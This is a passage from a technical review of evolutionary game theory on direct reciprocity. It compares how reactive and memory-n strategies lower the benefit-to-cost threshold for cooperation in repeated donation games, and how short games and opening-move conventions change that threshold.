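| Single star | infinite | none | 5 | 2.21 |
| Well-mixed, 50 players | −49 | none | 5.55 | 2.30 |
| Well-mixed, 7 players | −6 | none | 29 | 3.24 |

When τ is infinite, the threshold equals L. The same is nearly true in a large well-mixed population, so L is roughly the benefit-to-cost ratio required for cooperation when repetition alone supports it. When τ is above 1, the threshold is lower than both τ and L. On the ring, for example, the threshold for reactive-1 strategies is 1.57, compared with 2 for the ring alone and 5 for repetition alone. Tarnita and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in a game with three strategies (always cooperate,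 always defect and tit-for-tat) and players spread over many groups. With b/c below 3, even endless repetition could not make always defect rarer than average unless the population had some structure.

The difference between the two strategy sets looks largest in small well-mixed populations. If −L < τ < −1, no benefit is large enough, so reactive-1 strategies need at least seven players, while memory-1 strategies need only four. In such small groups, a player who helps a partner is helping a large share of the competition, and it matters a great deal whether the partner returns the help.

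### Where L comes from

We can derive L for a large well-mixed population from a formula in Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*. Write a(k, i) for the payoff of strategy k against strategy i. Under weak selection, a single k-player is more likely to take over a population of i-players than the reverse if

a(k, k) + a(k, i) − a(i, k) − a(i, i) > 0

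During a takeover, the share of k-players rises from almost none to all, so averaged over the takeover, both kinds of player meet k-players and i-players about equally often. The first two terms are a k-player's payoffs from these meetings, and the last two are an i-player's.

In the donation game, payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates. Let s(k) be the self-cooperation rate of k, and let g(k, i) be the rate at which k cooperates with i minus the rate at which i cooperates with k. Substituting these into the condition gives

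(b − c)[s(k) − s(i)] − (b + c)g(k, i) > 0

So k benefits when k-players cooperate with each other more than i-players do, because each player in a mutually cooperating pair gains b − c. But k suffers if it gives more to i-players than it gets back. With each unreturned act of cooperation, the k-player loses c and a competitor gains b, so the k-player falls behind by b + c.

For example, always cooperate has a self-cooperation rate of 1 and always defect has a rate of 0, while g = 1 when they meet. The left side is (b − c) − (b + c) = −2c, so defection wins however large b is. If tit-for-tat replaces always cooperate, g is 0 in an endless game, because one exploited round doesn't affect the long-run average. The left side is then b − c, so tit-for-tat wins whenever b > c.

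Antal and colleagues average this expression over all the strategies i in the set. The result for strategy k determines how much more or less common k is than it would be without selection. Call the average of g(k, i) over all i the strategy's net giving. To find the effect on cooperation, we multiply each strategy's result by its self-cooperation rate and average again. Two numbers survive:

- V, the variance of self-cooperation rates across the set.
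- K, the covariance between a strategy's self-cooperation rate and its net giving.

Selection raises the population's cooperation rate if (b − c)V > (b + c)K. Provided V is larger than K, this rearranges to

b/c > (V + K)/(V − K) = L

V measures how much there is to gain through selection, which would be nothing if all strategies cooperated equally with their own kind. K measures how far strategies that cooperate with their own kind also let others exploit them. In the one-shot game, V and K are equal because a strategy can cooperate with copies of itself only by cooperating with everyone, and L is then infinite. If K were 0, L would be 1 and any b above c would be enough.

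The general threshold follows from the same steps. Tarnita and colleagues showed that population structure changes the rare-mutation condition only by multiplying the payoffs between players with the same strategy by a coefficient σ, so V becomes σV. Allen and colleagues give σ = (τ + 1)/(τ − 1), and substituting this gives the threshold (Lτ + 1)/(τ + L). On a large ring σ is 3, so payoffs between players with the same strategy count three times as much as in a large well-mixed population.

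### The eight reactive-1 strategies

Each of the four deterministic reactive-1 rules can open with cooperation or defection. One of them, anti-tit-for-tat, cooperates after the opponent defects and defects after the opponent cooperates. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) call it "somewhat paradoxical" in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*.

| Response rule | Opening | Self-cooperation rate | Net giving |
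|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | 1 | 1/2 |
| Always cooperate | D | 1 | 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | 1 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | D | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-tit-for-tat | C | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Anti-tit-for-tat | D | 1/2 | −1/8 |
| Always defect | C | 0 | −1/2 |
| Always defect | D | 0 | −1/2 |

A player who always cooperates receives full cooperation from four of the eight strategies (always cooperate and tit-for-tat, with either opening) and none in the long run from the other four. This player gives 1 and receives 1/2 on average, for a net giving of 1/2. Tit-for-tat returns what it receives, so its net giving is 0. Two anti-tit-for-tat players with the same opening alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If their openings differ, the one who opened with cooperation cooperates forever and the other defects forever, which accounts for their net giving of 1/8 and −1/8.

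The mean self-cooperation rate is 1/2. Six strategies are 1/2 away from it and two are at it, so V = 6 × (1/4)/8 = 3/16. K is the average, over the eight strategies, of each strategy's distance from the mean times its net giving. The four unconditional strategies contribute 1/4 each and the rest contribute nothing, so K = 4 × (1/4)/8 = 1/8. L is therefore (3/16 + 2/16)/(3/16 − 2/16) = 5, as published.

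Only three strategies in this set cooperate fully with a copy of themselves, and two of them cooperate with everybody. The threshold is high because, two times out of three, a population that has reached full cooperation uses one of these two strategies, and any defector can exploit it without limit.

### The value of remembering your own moves

With memory-1 there are 16 rules and two openings, or 32 strategies. Two copies of a deterministic strategy always make the same move if nobody errs, so only the opening and the responses after CC and DD affect how often they cooperate. Those three choices produce the same mix of self-cooperation rates as in the reactive-1 set, so V is still 3/16. The published L then implies that K is 145/2048, or about 0.07, instead of 0.125. Working through all 32 × 32 pairings gives the same K.

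Twelve of the 32 strategies cooperate fully with a copy of themselves. Their net giving, averaged over the whole memory-1 set, is shown below. The four digits are the responses after CC, CD, DC and DD, and a dash marks a strategy that does not cooperate fully with its copy.

| Rule | Opens with C | Opens with D |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 (always cooperate) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1110 | 0.50 | – |
| 1100 | 0.50 | – |
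| 1101 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1011 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1010 (tit-for-tat) | 0 | – |
| 1001 (win-stay lose-shift) | −0.05 | −0.22 |
| 1000 (grim) | −0.38 | – |

The average is 0.19, compared with 0.33 for the three self-cooperating strategies in the reactive-1 set. Four of the twelve strategies still never defect, and a fifth defects only at the opening. But these pushovers are now a minority, and three strategies take more than they give.

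A reactive player has a single response to the other player's defection. If that response is to cooperate, two copies can recover from mutual defection, but a defector can exploit either of them forever. A player who also remembers their own move can tell mutual defection (DD) from cooperating while the other player defected (CD). A win-stay lose-shift player cooperates after DD, which brings two copies back to cooperation, and defects after CD, which limits what an exploiter can gain. A grim player defects forever after one defection, exploiting the other player if they keep cooperating. Without mistakes, this loses it nothing against its own copies, since neither ever defects first.

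Comparing the eight-strategy example with the memory-1 table explains the difference between 5 and 2.21. In both sets, three in eight strategies cooperate with their own kind, but other strategies exploit them less in the memory-1 set.

Baek and colleagues had compared these kinds of strategies in 2016 with a different method. In their model, a well-mixed population of 100 players played an endless donation game. Mutations were rare enough that the whole population used one strategy at a time, but each move went wrong 1% of the time, and selection was not always weak. They compared four sets of strategies, the deterministic and stochastic versions of reactive-1 and memory-1.

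With deterministic reactive-1 strategies, the population cycled from always defect to tit-for-tat to always cooperate and back to always defect. In Baek and colleagues' main example, it spent 61.9% of its time at always defect. With deterministic memory-1 strategies and a low cost of cooperation, win-stay lose-shift was the most common strategy, at 26.0% against 10.9% for always defect. When the cost was high, always defect led with 26.6% and win-stay lose-shift fell to 7.8%. Under strong selection and a low cost, win-stay lose-shift could reach nearly 100%. Baek and colleagues concluded that memory-1 strategies are generally better for cooperation than reactive-1 strategies, which agrees with the ranking by L, although they measured something else.

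They also expected that two rounds of memory would help further, particularly where win-stay lose-shift becomes unstable, but did not test it.

### More than one round

Sun and colleagues found that when the game never ends and nobody errs, L continues to fall as n grows, and memory-n strategies typically do better than reactive-n strategies. V and K help explain both findings, though less exactly than they do for one round.

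Two copies of the same strategy make identical moves against each other at every memory length, so a player who sees both sides' moves learns no more than a reactive player does. If every opening counts equally, memory-n and reactive-n sets therefore have the same V for any n, and their values of L differ only because of K.

When a memory-n player meets a copy of itself, the only records that can arise are those in which both players made the same move in each of the n rounds. These make up 2ⁿ of the 4ⁿ possible records, or half at n = 1, a quarter at n = 2 and an eighth at n = 3. The player never uses its responses to the other records against a copy, but those responses govern most encounters with strangers. As n grows, a strategy's behaviour towards copies is therefore less closely related to its behaviour towards strangers, and a strategy drawn at random can be fully cooperative with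 copies and unforgiving with strangers. This should make K small relative to V. A reactive-n player has no responses that it uses only against strangers, because a copy could also produce any record of moves that a stranger can. It still gains something from a longer memory, since strangers and copies more often produce different sequences of moves.

V also changes with n, falling from 0.19 at n = 1 to 5/36, or about 0.14, at n = 2. The second value comes from listing the 16 possible responses to two rounds of identical moves, together with the four possible pairs of opening moves. Strategies that remember two rounds have more ways to fall into mixed patterns with a copy, such as two cooperations followed by a defection, so a smaller share of them cooperate always or never. On its own, this would raise L. For L to fall below the memory-1 value of 2.21, K has to drop from 0.07 to below 0.052,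 a larger proportional fall than that of V. The advantage of remembering a second round can't come from a greater share of strategies that cooperate with their own kind, because 24 of every 64 cooperate with a copy in more than half of the rounds at both n = 1 and n = 2. All 24 cooperate in every round at n = 1, but only 17 do at n = 2.

V and K are averages, so we can estimate them for longer memories from a random sample of strategy pairs instead of playing every pair. For each sampled pair, we can play the two strategies against each other and against their own copies, then average the results across the sample.

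### What the threshold leaves out

Under weak selection, no strategy ever becomes much more common than any other, so crossing the threshold changes very little. The formulas of Antal and colleagues put the long-run cooperation rate in a large well-mixed population at

1/2 + (wN/2)[(b − c)V − (b + c)K]

When b = 3 and c = 1, the ratio b/c is above the threshold for memory-1 strategies and below the threshold for reactive-1 strategies. At wN = 0.1, close to the value at which Antal and colleagues checked their theory against simulations, the population cooperates in 50.5% of its moves with memory-1 strategies and 49.4% with reactive-1 strategies. Sun and colleagues mean a difference of this kind when they write that selection favours cooperation. A weak-selection threshold can't explain on its own why some human groups cooperate most of the time. Stronger selection, which a later section takes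 up, can produce much larger differences.

A lower threshold also doesn't guarantee more cooperation at every b. The formula above can be rewritten as 1/2 + (wN/2)(V − K)(b − Lc), so V − K determines how fast cooperation increases once b has passed the threshold. V − K is 0.063 for reactive-1 strategies and 0.117 for memory-1 strategies, so memory-1 has both the lower threshold and the faster increase. At n = 2, V is only 0.139. Unless L for memory-2 is below about 1.38, V − K is smaller than for memory-1, and at a sufficiently high b the memory-1 population cooperates more despite its higher threshold. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) makes a similar point about networks, that the critical ratio alone is not enough to compare how well two structures support cooperation.

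The threshold L also depends on which strategies are in the set. Since all of them are almost equally common, a rule that people are unlikely to think of, such as anti-tit-for-tat, influences L as much as tit-for-tat does. If we keep only always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat, with their usual openings, V is 2/9 and K is 1/9, so L is 3 instead of 5. (Cooperation without selection is also higher in this set, at two thirds, and the threshold refers to that level.) Leaving out five unusual strategies thus lowers the threshold by two fifths, a large part of the reduction that comes from remembering the player's own move as well as the opponent's. Antal and colleagues show that strategies that arise with unequal probability can be handled by listing each one in proportion to its probability. But this requires a probability for every strategy, and there is no obvious way to decide how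 likely people are to come up with each of the 65,536 memory-2 rules.

Baek and colleagues ran into this problem with stochastic strategies. When they drew each new strategy's cooperation probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, allowing stochastic strategies increased cooperation among reactive-1 players if the cost of cooperation was low, because generous tit-for-tat became possible. It did not increase cooperation among memory-1 players at low cost, because strategies close to win-stay lose-shift could invade the exact rule and were easier to exploit. When they drew probabilities mostly close to 0 or 1 and reduced the error rate from 1% to 0.01%, cooperation among stochastic memory-1 players rose considerably, especially at intermediate costs. Sun and colleagues, who used only deterministic strategies for the endless game without errors, found in their other settings that deterministic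 sets tend to support more cooperation than stochastic ones. That tendency seems right, but the reactive-1 result is an exception, and the comparison depends on how new strategies arise.

One strategy from the 2016 study shows how much this can matter. Over a range of intermediate costs, weak selection favoured the rule 0100 more than any other stochastic memory-1 strategy, even though it cooperates only after the player has cooperated and the other has defected, which seems to invite exploitation. Against almost every randomly drawn opponent it behaves like always defect, while two copies cooperate some of the time after one of them makes a mistake. Always defect could easily invade it, but a random draw from a continuous range almost never produces exactly always defect. Baek and colleagues compare this behaviour to rudimentary kin recognition, and K also favours it.

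Finally, Sun and colleagues compare a population where everyone draws on short-memory strategies with one where everyone draws on long-memory strategies, but they don't let the two compete. Schmid and colleagues point out that in much of the literature on direct reciprocity, all competitors likewise have the same strategy space. Their memory dilemma, in which reactive-1 players displace memory-1 players and everyone earns less, can't arise in such a model. A low L means that a population would cooperate more readily if all its members had longer memories, but it doesn't imply that a single player with a longer memory would do better than its neighbours, or that evolution would lengthen anyone's memory.

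## Why does the advantage disappear when interactions are brief?

Longer memory helps little in a short game because there are few past rounds to remember. Sun and colleagues found that remembering more rounds helps cooperation less as the continuation probability δ falls. Responding to both players' moves, rather than only the other player's, also stops helping. Memory-1 strategies support more cooperation than reactive-1 strategies when δ is high and errors are rare, but reactive-1 strategies do better otherwise. This holds for both deterministic and stochastic strategies. Reactive-n strategies with longer memories also hold up better in short games than memory-n strategies do.

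### How much of the game a full memory covers

A memory of n rounds fills only after n rounds. The game continues past that point with probability δⁿ. If it does, the expected number of further rounds is the same as at the start, so the rounds after the first n also make up a share δⁿ of all expected rounds.

| δ | Expected rounds | Share after round 1 | Share after round 2 | Share after round 3 |
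|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 98% | 97% |

At δ = 0.5, seven eighths of all play takes place before a three-round memory is full. At δ = 0.99, only 3% does, so the time spent filling the memory matters almost as little as it would in an endless game.

Rules that wait for more evidence also lose more in a short game. Against a permanent defector, a tit-for-tat player cooperates once and a tit-for-two-tats player cooperates twice. At δ = 0.5, the tit-for-tat player cooperates without return in 50% of expected rounds and the tit-for-two-tats player in 75%.

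### The eight reactive-1 strategies when the game can end

The smallest strategy set shows how a shorter game raises L, the benefit-to-cost ratio that a large well-mixed population needs. As before, L = (V + K)/(V − K), where V is the variance of self-cooperation rates and K is their covariance with net giving.

Let x be 1 if strategy i opens with cooperation and 0 if it opens with defection, and let p_C and p_D be its responses to cooperation and defection. The rate at which i cooperates with j is then

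C_ij = (1−δ)x + δ[p_D + (p_C − p_D)C_ji]

The opening move has weight 1−δ, and all later moves together have weight δ. Each later move depends on what j did one round earlier, so j's cooperation rate appears on the right side of the equation. Writing the same equation for j gives two linear equations in two unknowns. For tit-for-tat against always defect, C_ji is 0 and C_ij is 1−δ, as in the earlier example.

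Solving the equations for all pairs gives the self-cooperation rates and net giving in the table below, which lists four of the eight strategies. The other four are mirror images of these, with C and D swapped throughout, so a self-cooperation rate of s becomes 1 − s and net giving changes sign.

| Strategy | Self-cooperation, δ = 0.5 | Net giving, δ = 0.5 | Self-cooperation, δ = 0.9 | Net giving, δ = 0.9 | Self-cooperation, δ = 1 | Net giving, δ = 1 |
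|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate, opens with C | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Always cooperate, opens with D | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with C | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-tit-for-tat, opens with C | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Tit-for-tat accounts for most of the change. In an endless game it gives exactly as much as it receives, but in a game of two expected rounds it gives 0.24 more than it receives. That gap is nearly half as large as the gap for unconditional cooperation. It arises because every opponent who defects in the first round profits from tit-for-tat's opening cooperation, and the game often ends before tit-for-tat can retaliate.

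At δ = 0.5, V is 19/144 and K is 15/144, so L is 34/4 = 8.5, compared with 5 in the endless game. The difference between V and K has a simple form at every δ:

V − K = δ²/[4(1+δ)²]

This falls to zero as δ falls to zero. At δ = 0, only the opening move counts, V and K are both 1/4, and L is infinite, as in the one-shot game.

As games get longer, L dips from about 5.0 at δ = 0.8 to about 4.9 near δ = 0.9, then returns to 5 at δ = 1. Sun and colleagues' results have the same shallow dip. L rises again because of unconditional strategies whose opening differs from the rest of their play. A player who opens with defection and then always cooperates has a self-cooperation rate of 0.9 at δ = 0.9 and 1 at δ = 1. As these strategies' cooperation rates move closer to 0 or 1, they raise V + K without widening the gap between V and K, because unconditional strategies add equally to both. Between δ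 = 0.9 and 1, this slightly outweighs the remaining improvement in tit-for-tat.

These odd strategies matter because a modeller might leave them out. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) plots cooperation against δ for different strategy sets, using a population of 20, selection that was not weak, and payoffs equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1. Cooperation was higher when the set held only always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat than when it held every strategy that responds to the opponent's last move. In the full set, players who cooperate once and then always defect can be about as common as those who always defect. A modeller choosing strategies by hand is unlikely to pick that one, but in a short game it gets much of the benefit of seeming cooperative.

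The weak-selection formula leads to the same conclusion. For the three familiar strategies, V is 2/9 and K is (2−δ)/9, so L = (4−δ)/δ. L is therefore 7 at δ = 0.5 and 19 at δ = 0.2, compared with 8.5 and 49 for all eight strategies. García and Traulsen accept the use of small models but want modellers to check them against a set that includes every strategy of the same complexity.

### Why one's own last move can be a distraction

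The same calculation for the 32 memory-1 strategies shows where the ranking of the two sets reverses. Copies of a deterministic strategy still make identical moves if nobody errs, so V is the same for both sets at every δ and only K differs.

| δ | Expected rounds | V | V − K, reactive-1 | V − K, memory-1 | L, reactive-1 | L, memory-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.153 | 0.0133 | 0.0127 | 22.0 | 23.2 |
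| 0.5 | 2 | 0.132 | 0.0278 | 0.0318 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.148 | 0.0494 | 0.0759 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.165 | 0.0561 | 0.0951 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 1 | endless | 0.188 | 0.0625 | 0.1167 | 5 | 2.2 |

Without errors, the lines cross at δ ≈ 0.36, or about 1.6 expected rounds. Below that, reactive-1 strategies need a smaller benefit, but L is above 15 for both sets, so the reactive strategies are ahead only where neither set does much for cooperation. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium at δ = 0.36 once b/c reaches 2.8, so cooperation needs a far larger benefit to be favoured under weak selection than to be an equilibrium. The memory-1 advantage also builds up quickly. With five expected rounds, L is already down to 2.9, most of the way to its value in an endless game.

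The reversal arises in the third round. When a randomly drawn memory-1 player opens with cooperation against a randomly drawn opponent, the second round has the same outcome as the first with probability 1/4. The player then responds to the same record as before and must cooperate again. Otherwise the record is new, and the player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The probability of cooperating in round three is therefore 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8, compared with 3/8 for a player who opened with defection. In the reactive-1 set, the probability is 1/2 for both, because the third move depends only on the opponent's second move.

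A rule that includes the player's own move thus makes the player somewhat more likely to repeat it. Players who start by cooperating tend to continue, even with opponents who don't reciprocate, and this raises K. In longer games, the more discriminating responses described in the last section outweigh this effect, but there is little time for that in a game that rarely reaches a fourth round.

The effect of δ on a population depends on who meets whom. On a large ring, the threshold at δ = 0.5 is 1.71 for reactive-1 strategies and 1.68 for memory-1 strategies, compared with 1.57 and 1.29 in the endless game. The effect is stronger in a small well-mixed group. At δ = 0.5, a group must have at least ten members instead of seven for any benefit to be large enough with reactive-1 strategies, and at least nine instead of four with memory-1 strategies.

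### What does a player do before the memory is full?

A player with one round of memory has a full record to act on after the opening move. A player with three rounds of memory has no full record until round four, so the modeler must also specify how that player behaves in rounds two and three. There are two natural conventions for this, and the choice between them matters a great deal in a short game.

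One convention fixes the first n moves of a strategy with an n-round memory in advance. *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mathieu and Delahaye, 2017) uses this convention in computer tournaments between complete sets of strategies. A player with a two-round memory makes two predetermined moves and starts responding in round three.

The other convention lets players use whatever history exists. In *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kretz (2011) gives each player a separate rule for each round until the memory is full, which makes the sets of strategies larger. For strategies that use the player's own last move and the opponent's last two, Mathieu and Delahaye's set has 1,024 strategies and Kretz's has 8,192.

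The earlier claim that memory-2 strategies include every memory-1 strategy holds for the responses but not for fixed openings. Tit-for-tat must react in round two to what the opponent did in round one, and a memory-2 player with two fixed opening moves can't do that. Mathieu and Delahaye note that inclusion between their classes fails "because of the beginning" whenever the longest memory differs. Under this convention, lengthening the memory adds some strategies but removes those that respond early.

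Glynatsi and colleagues leave the first n moves of a reactive-n strategy unspecified, on the grounds that they tend not to matter in endless games without discounting. Sun and colleagues build on that definition, but they also study games with δ below 1, where early moves do matter. Their memory-n strategy specifies the initial moves and the probability of cooperating after each complete record of n rounds, but not how to respond to shorter records. Under this definition, a player with a three-round memory makes three moves before responding to anything.

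If a player with n rounds of memory must play n fixed opening moves, part of the disadvantage of long memory in short games follows from the definition. During the opening, the player makes the same moves against a stranger as against a copy, and the stranger's own opening doesn't depend on the player's strategy. Those rounds contribute equally to V and K, just as in the one-shot game. Any difference between V and K must come from the later rounds, which make up δⁿ of expected play. At δ = 0.5, a player with three rounds of memory and fixed openings is unresponsive for 87.5% of expected play, whereas a player who used all available history would be unresponsive only in the first round, or 50%. At δ = 0.9, the figures are 27% and 10%.

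To see how much this matters, we can calculate L for very small δ, where only the first few rounds contribute. The results assume that strategies are deterministic, there are no errors, and every opening and response is equally likely.

| Strategy set | L when δ is close to 0 |
|---|---|
| Reactive-1 | 2/δ² |
| Memory-1 | 2.7/δ² |
| Reactive-2, first two moves fixed | 8/δ³ |
| Memory-2, first two moves fixed | 10.7/δ³ |
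| Reactive-2 or memory-2, second move responds to round one | 4/δ² |

At δ = 0.1, L is about 200 for reactive-1 strategies, roughly 400 for two-round strategies that can respond in round two, and several thousand for reactive-2 strategies that can't. No population would cooperate at any of these ratios, so the numbers are useful only for identifying the cause. Most of the penalty for a second round of memory disappears when players can respond in round two to the one round they have seen.

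Some of the effect remains, and it does come from the larger strategy set. If two copies of a strategy with one round of memory cooperate in rounds one and two, they will also cooperate in round three, because they are responding to the same record as in round two. Copies with two rounds of memory see a two-round record for the first time in round three, and their randomly drawn strategy may prescribe either response to it. Early cooperation is therefore a weaker predictor of whether they will keep cooperating.

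The two conventions therefore lead to different conclusions about short games. Under both, the abilities that only a long memory provides can affect at most a share δⁿ of play, so any advantage must fade as δ falls. The fixed openings are the main reason a longer memory would do markedly worse than a shorter one in a short game. They make a player ignore a partner's first defection until two more rounds have passed, which a person with a good memory does not do.

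*A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy for 20-round games that makes good use of a partial record. Its moves are based on the last two rounds, with a separate rule for round two, when only one round has been played. If the player cooperated in round one and the opponent defected, the player cooperates again in round two. After that, the player copies the opponent's last move, but returns to cooperation after two successive rounds of mutual defection. The strategy therefore forgives a defection in round one but answers the same defection in round ten with defection.

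If two such players open with different moves, the one who cooperated does so again, the one who defected copies the other's cooperation, and both cooperate from round two onwards. Two tit-for-tat players who open this way take turns exploiting each other until the game ends. With the payoffs in that study (5, 3, 1 and 0), the tit-for-tat players average 2.5 per round and the others 2.975. A strategy whose first two moves are fixed in advance could not make this repair in round two, and in a game of two or three rounds there might be no later chance.

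### Tournaments with different numbers of rounds

Kretz varied the number of rounds directly. In his tournament, every deterministic strategy of a given memory size plays every other strategy, and in one version also itself, for a set number of rounds. He then removes strategies that score below average, recalculates the scores among the rest, and repeats until one strategy is left or all those left score the same. Although the number of rounds is fixed, the strategies can't single out the last one for defection, because they have no way to count rounds after the opening phase.

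Three of his 17 payoff tables are donation games with a constant added to every payoff. Their benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) are 1.5, 2 and 3. The table below shows how many rounds it took for the list of winners to stop changing in each of these games when strategies also played themselves.

| Opponent's moves remembered | Strategies | b/c = 3 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
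| 2 | 128 | 350 | 383 | 179 |
| 3 | 32,768 | about 27,000 | about 24,000 | about 9,000 |

The first row covers the same eight reactive-1 strategies as before. Always defect scored highest against the full set in every case, but once the easily exploited strategies were gone, only tit-for-tat survived. This outcome required a longer game when cooperation was worth less, consistent with the general rule.

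The other rows are harder to interpret. A strategy that scores slightly below average is eliminated, so in a field of thousands, tiny differences can change the list of winners long after the general picture is clear. The rows therefore don't mean that cooperation among players with longer memories needs hundreds or thousands of rounds. Kretz treats the three-move results as preliminary, partly because rounding errors might have affected them. The tournament does show that when memories are longer, the success of particular strategies depends on the number of rounds over a much wider range of game lengths. For some payoff tables, the winners even alternated from one number of rounds to the next. Kretz recommends that researchers check whether 20 rounds more or fewer would change their results.

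In his two-move tournament, the same four strategies won at b/c = 1.5 and b/c = 2. All four open with cooperation. In round two, two of them copy the opponent's first move and two cooperate regardless. From round three on, each copies one earlier move, either the opponent's last or the one before it. Responding in round two made no difference to who won in games this long, as one would expect when play lasts for hundreds of rounds. None of the four combined the two moves it could remember, but the winners at b/c = 3 included a variant of tit-for-two-tats, which needs both.

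Cooperative strategies did somewhat better overall as memory size grew, but Kretz is unsure that memory was the reason, because a larger set of strategies also gives cooperators more cooperative partners. When strategies did not play against themselves, always defect won the one-move tournament for all three donation games, since tit-for-tat had lost one of its few good partners. In the two-move tournament, strategies that open with cooperation won whether or not they played against their own copies, because the set contained enough others that behaved almost like them.

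## How does a strategy use several remembered rounds to keep cooperation stable?

A player who remembers several rounds can respond more mildly to a single defection than to a run of them. But if the response is too mild, the other player gains by defecting. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi and colleagues derived how mild the response can be when players react only to each other's last n moves in an infinitely repeated donation game.

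They looked for partner strategies, which never defect first and form a Nash equilibrium. Two partners cooperate in every round, and neither can earn more than b − c by switching strategies. With one round of memory, these are the full-cooperation equilibria described earlier, which forgive a defection with probability at most 1 − c/b. They wanted to find the equivalent conditions for longer memories.

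### Which opponents to test against

A reactive-n player's next move depends only on the opponent's last n moves. An opponent who remembers those moves therefore knows how likely the player is to cooperate, and learns nothing more from the player's past moves. Using an averaging argument like that of Press and Dyson, Glynatsi and colleagues proved that any opponent can switch to a rule based only on their own last n moves without changing either side's payoff. We therefore need to test a candidate strategy only against rules of this kind, even though opponents may have much longer memories.

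The best such rule need not involve chance, for the same reason that a memory-n strategy always has a deterministic best reply. There are 2ⁿ possible records of a player's own last n moves, and a deterministic rule chooses to cooperate or defect after each one, so there are 16 rules to test for n = 2 and at most 256 for n = 3.

A deterministic player who looks only at their own past moves ends up repeating a fixed pattern. The 16 such rules for n = 2 produce only six patterns: C, D, CD, CCD, CDD and CCDD.

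All of them lead to the same kind of test. An opponent who defects in a share d of rounds saves dc per round compared with full cooperation. To make this unprofitable, the reactive player must withhold enough cooperation to cost the opponent at least as much, and each withheld act costs the opponent b. Over the whole pattern, the player's average probability of cooperating can therefore be at most

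1 − d(c/b)

### Two or three remembered rounds

A reactive-2 strategy has four probabilities of cooperating, p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD). The letters list only the opponent's moves, older first, so CD means the opponent cooperated two rounds ago and defected in the last round. A partner must have p(CC) = 1, and the other conditions come from considering two deviations.

**Always defecting.** The player always sees DD, so the opponent earns b·p(DD) per round. This is no more than b − c if

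p(DD) ≤ 1 − c/b

**Alternating between cooperation and defection.** In every two rounds, the player sees CD once and DC once, and the opponent pays c once. The opponent earns b[p(CD) + p(DC)] − c over the two rounds, which must not exceed 2(b − c). This gives

[p(CD) + p(DC)]/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b)

The remaining patterns add no new conditions. For example, an opponent who repeats CDD shows the player CD, DD and DC once each per cycle. The three probabilities must then add up to at most 3 − 2c/b, which follows from adding the two conditions above.

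Only the average of p(CD) and p(DC) matters, because every opponent produces the records CD and DC equally often in the long run. This is because each run of defections starts with CD and ends with DC.

Let b = 2 and c = 1. An opponent who always cooperates with a partner earns 1 per round, so a strategy fails if either deviation earns more than that.

| Strategy | p(CD) | p(DC) | p(DD) | Alternating opponent earns | Permanent defector earns | Partner? |
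|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded response | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Delayed tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | No |

Tit-for-two-tats, probably the best-known strategy that needs two rounds of memory, fails to keep cooperation stable however large the benefit b is. It never punishes an isolated defection, so an opponent can defect in every other round and still receive b every round. Delayed tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's move from two rounds ago, also cooperates in the round right after an isolated defection. But it punishes the defection one round later, and in an endless game this is enough to keep cooperation stable.

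With three remembered rounds, five patterns determine the conditions. The last column gives the limits for b/c = 2.

| Opponent's repeating pattern | Share of defections | Highest average cooperation | At b/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCD | 1/3 | 1 − c/(3b) | 0.83 |
| CD | 1/2 | 1 − c/(2b) | 0.75 |
| CCDD | 1/2 | 1 − c/(2b) | 0.75 |
| CDD | 2/3 | 1 − 2c/(3b) | 0.67 |
| D | 1 | 1 − c/b | 0.50 |

Each average is taken over the records that the pattern produces, which for CCD are CCD, CDC and DCC. The list of patterns is short because, by the theorem of Lesigang and colleagues, the opponent needs to look at only two of their own moves, and rules of that kind produce just these five patterns and full cooperation. The same reasoning leaves up to 18 patterns for a reactive-4 player. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the number of conditions grows even faster because payoffs also depend on which moves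 coincide. Glynatsi and colleagues stopped at three rounds for this reason.

### Strategies that only count defections

The conditions become much simpler if the player considers only how many times the opponent defected in the last n rounds, and not when. For these counting strategies, Glynatsi and colleagues found a rule that holds for any n. After n cooperative moves a partner always cooperates, and after k defections in the last n rounds it cooperates with probability at most

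1 − (k/n)(c/b)

For b/c = 2, the limits are:

| Defections remembered | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 2 | – | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.625 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.5 |

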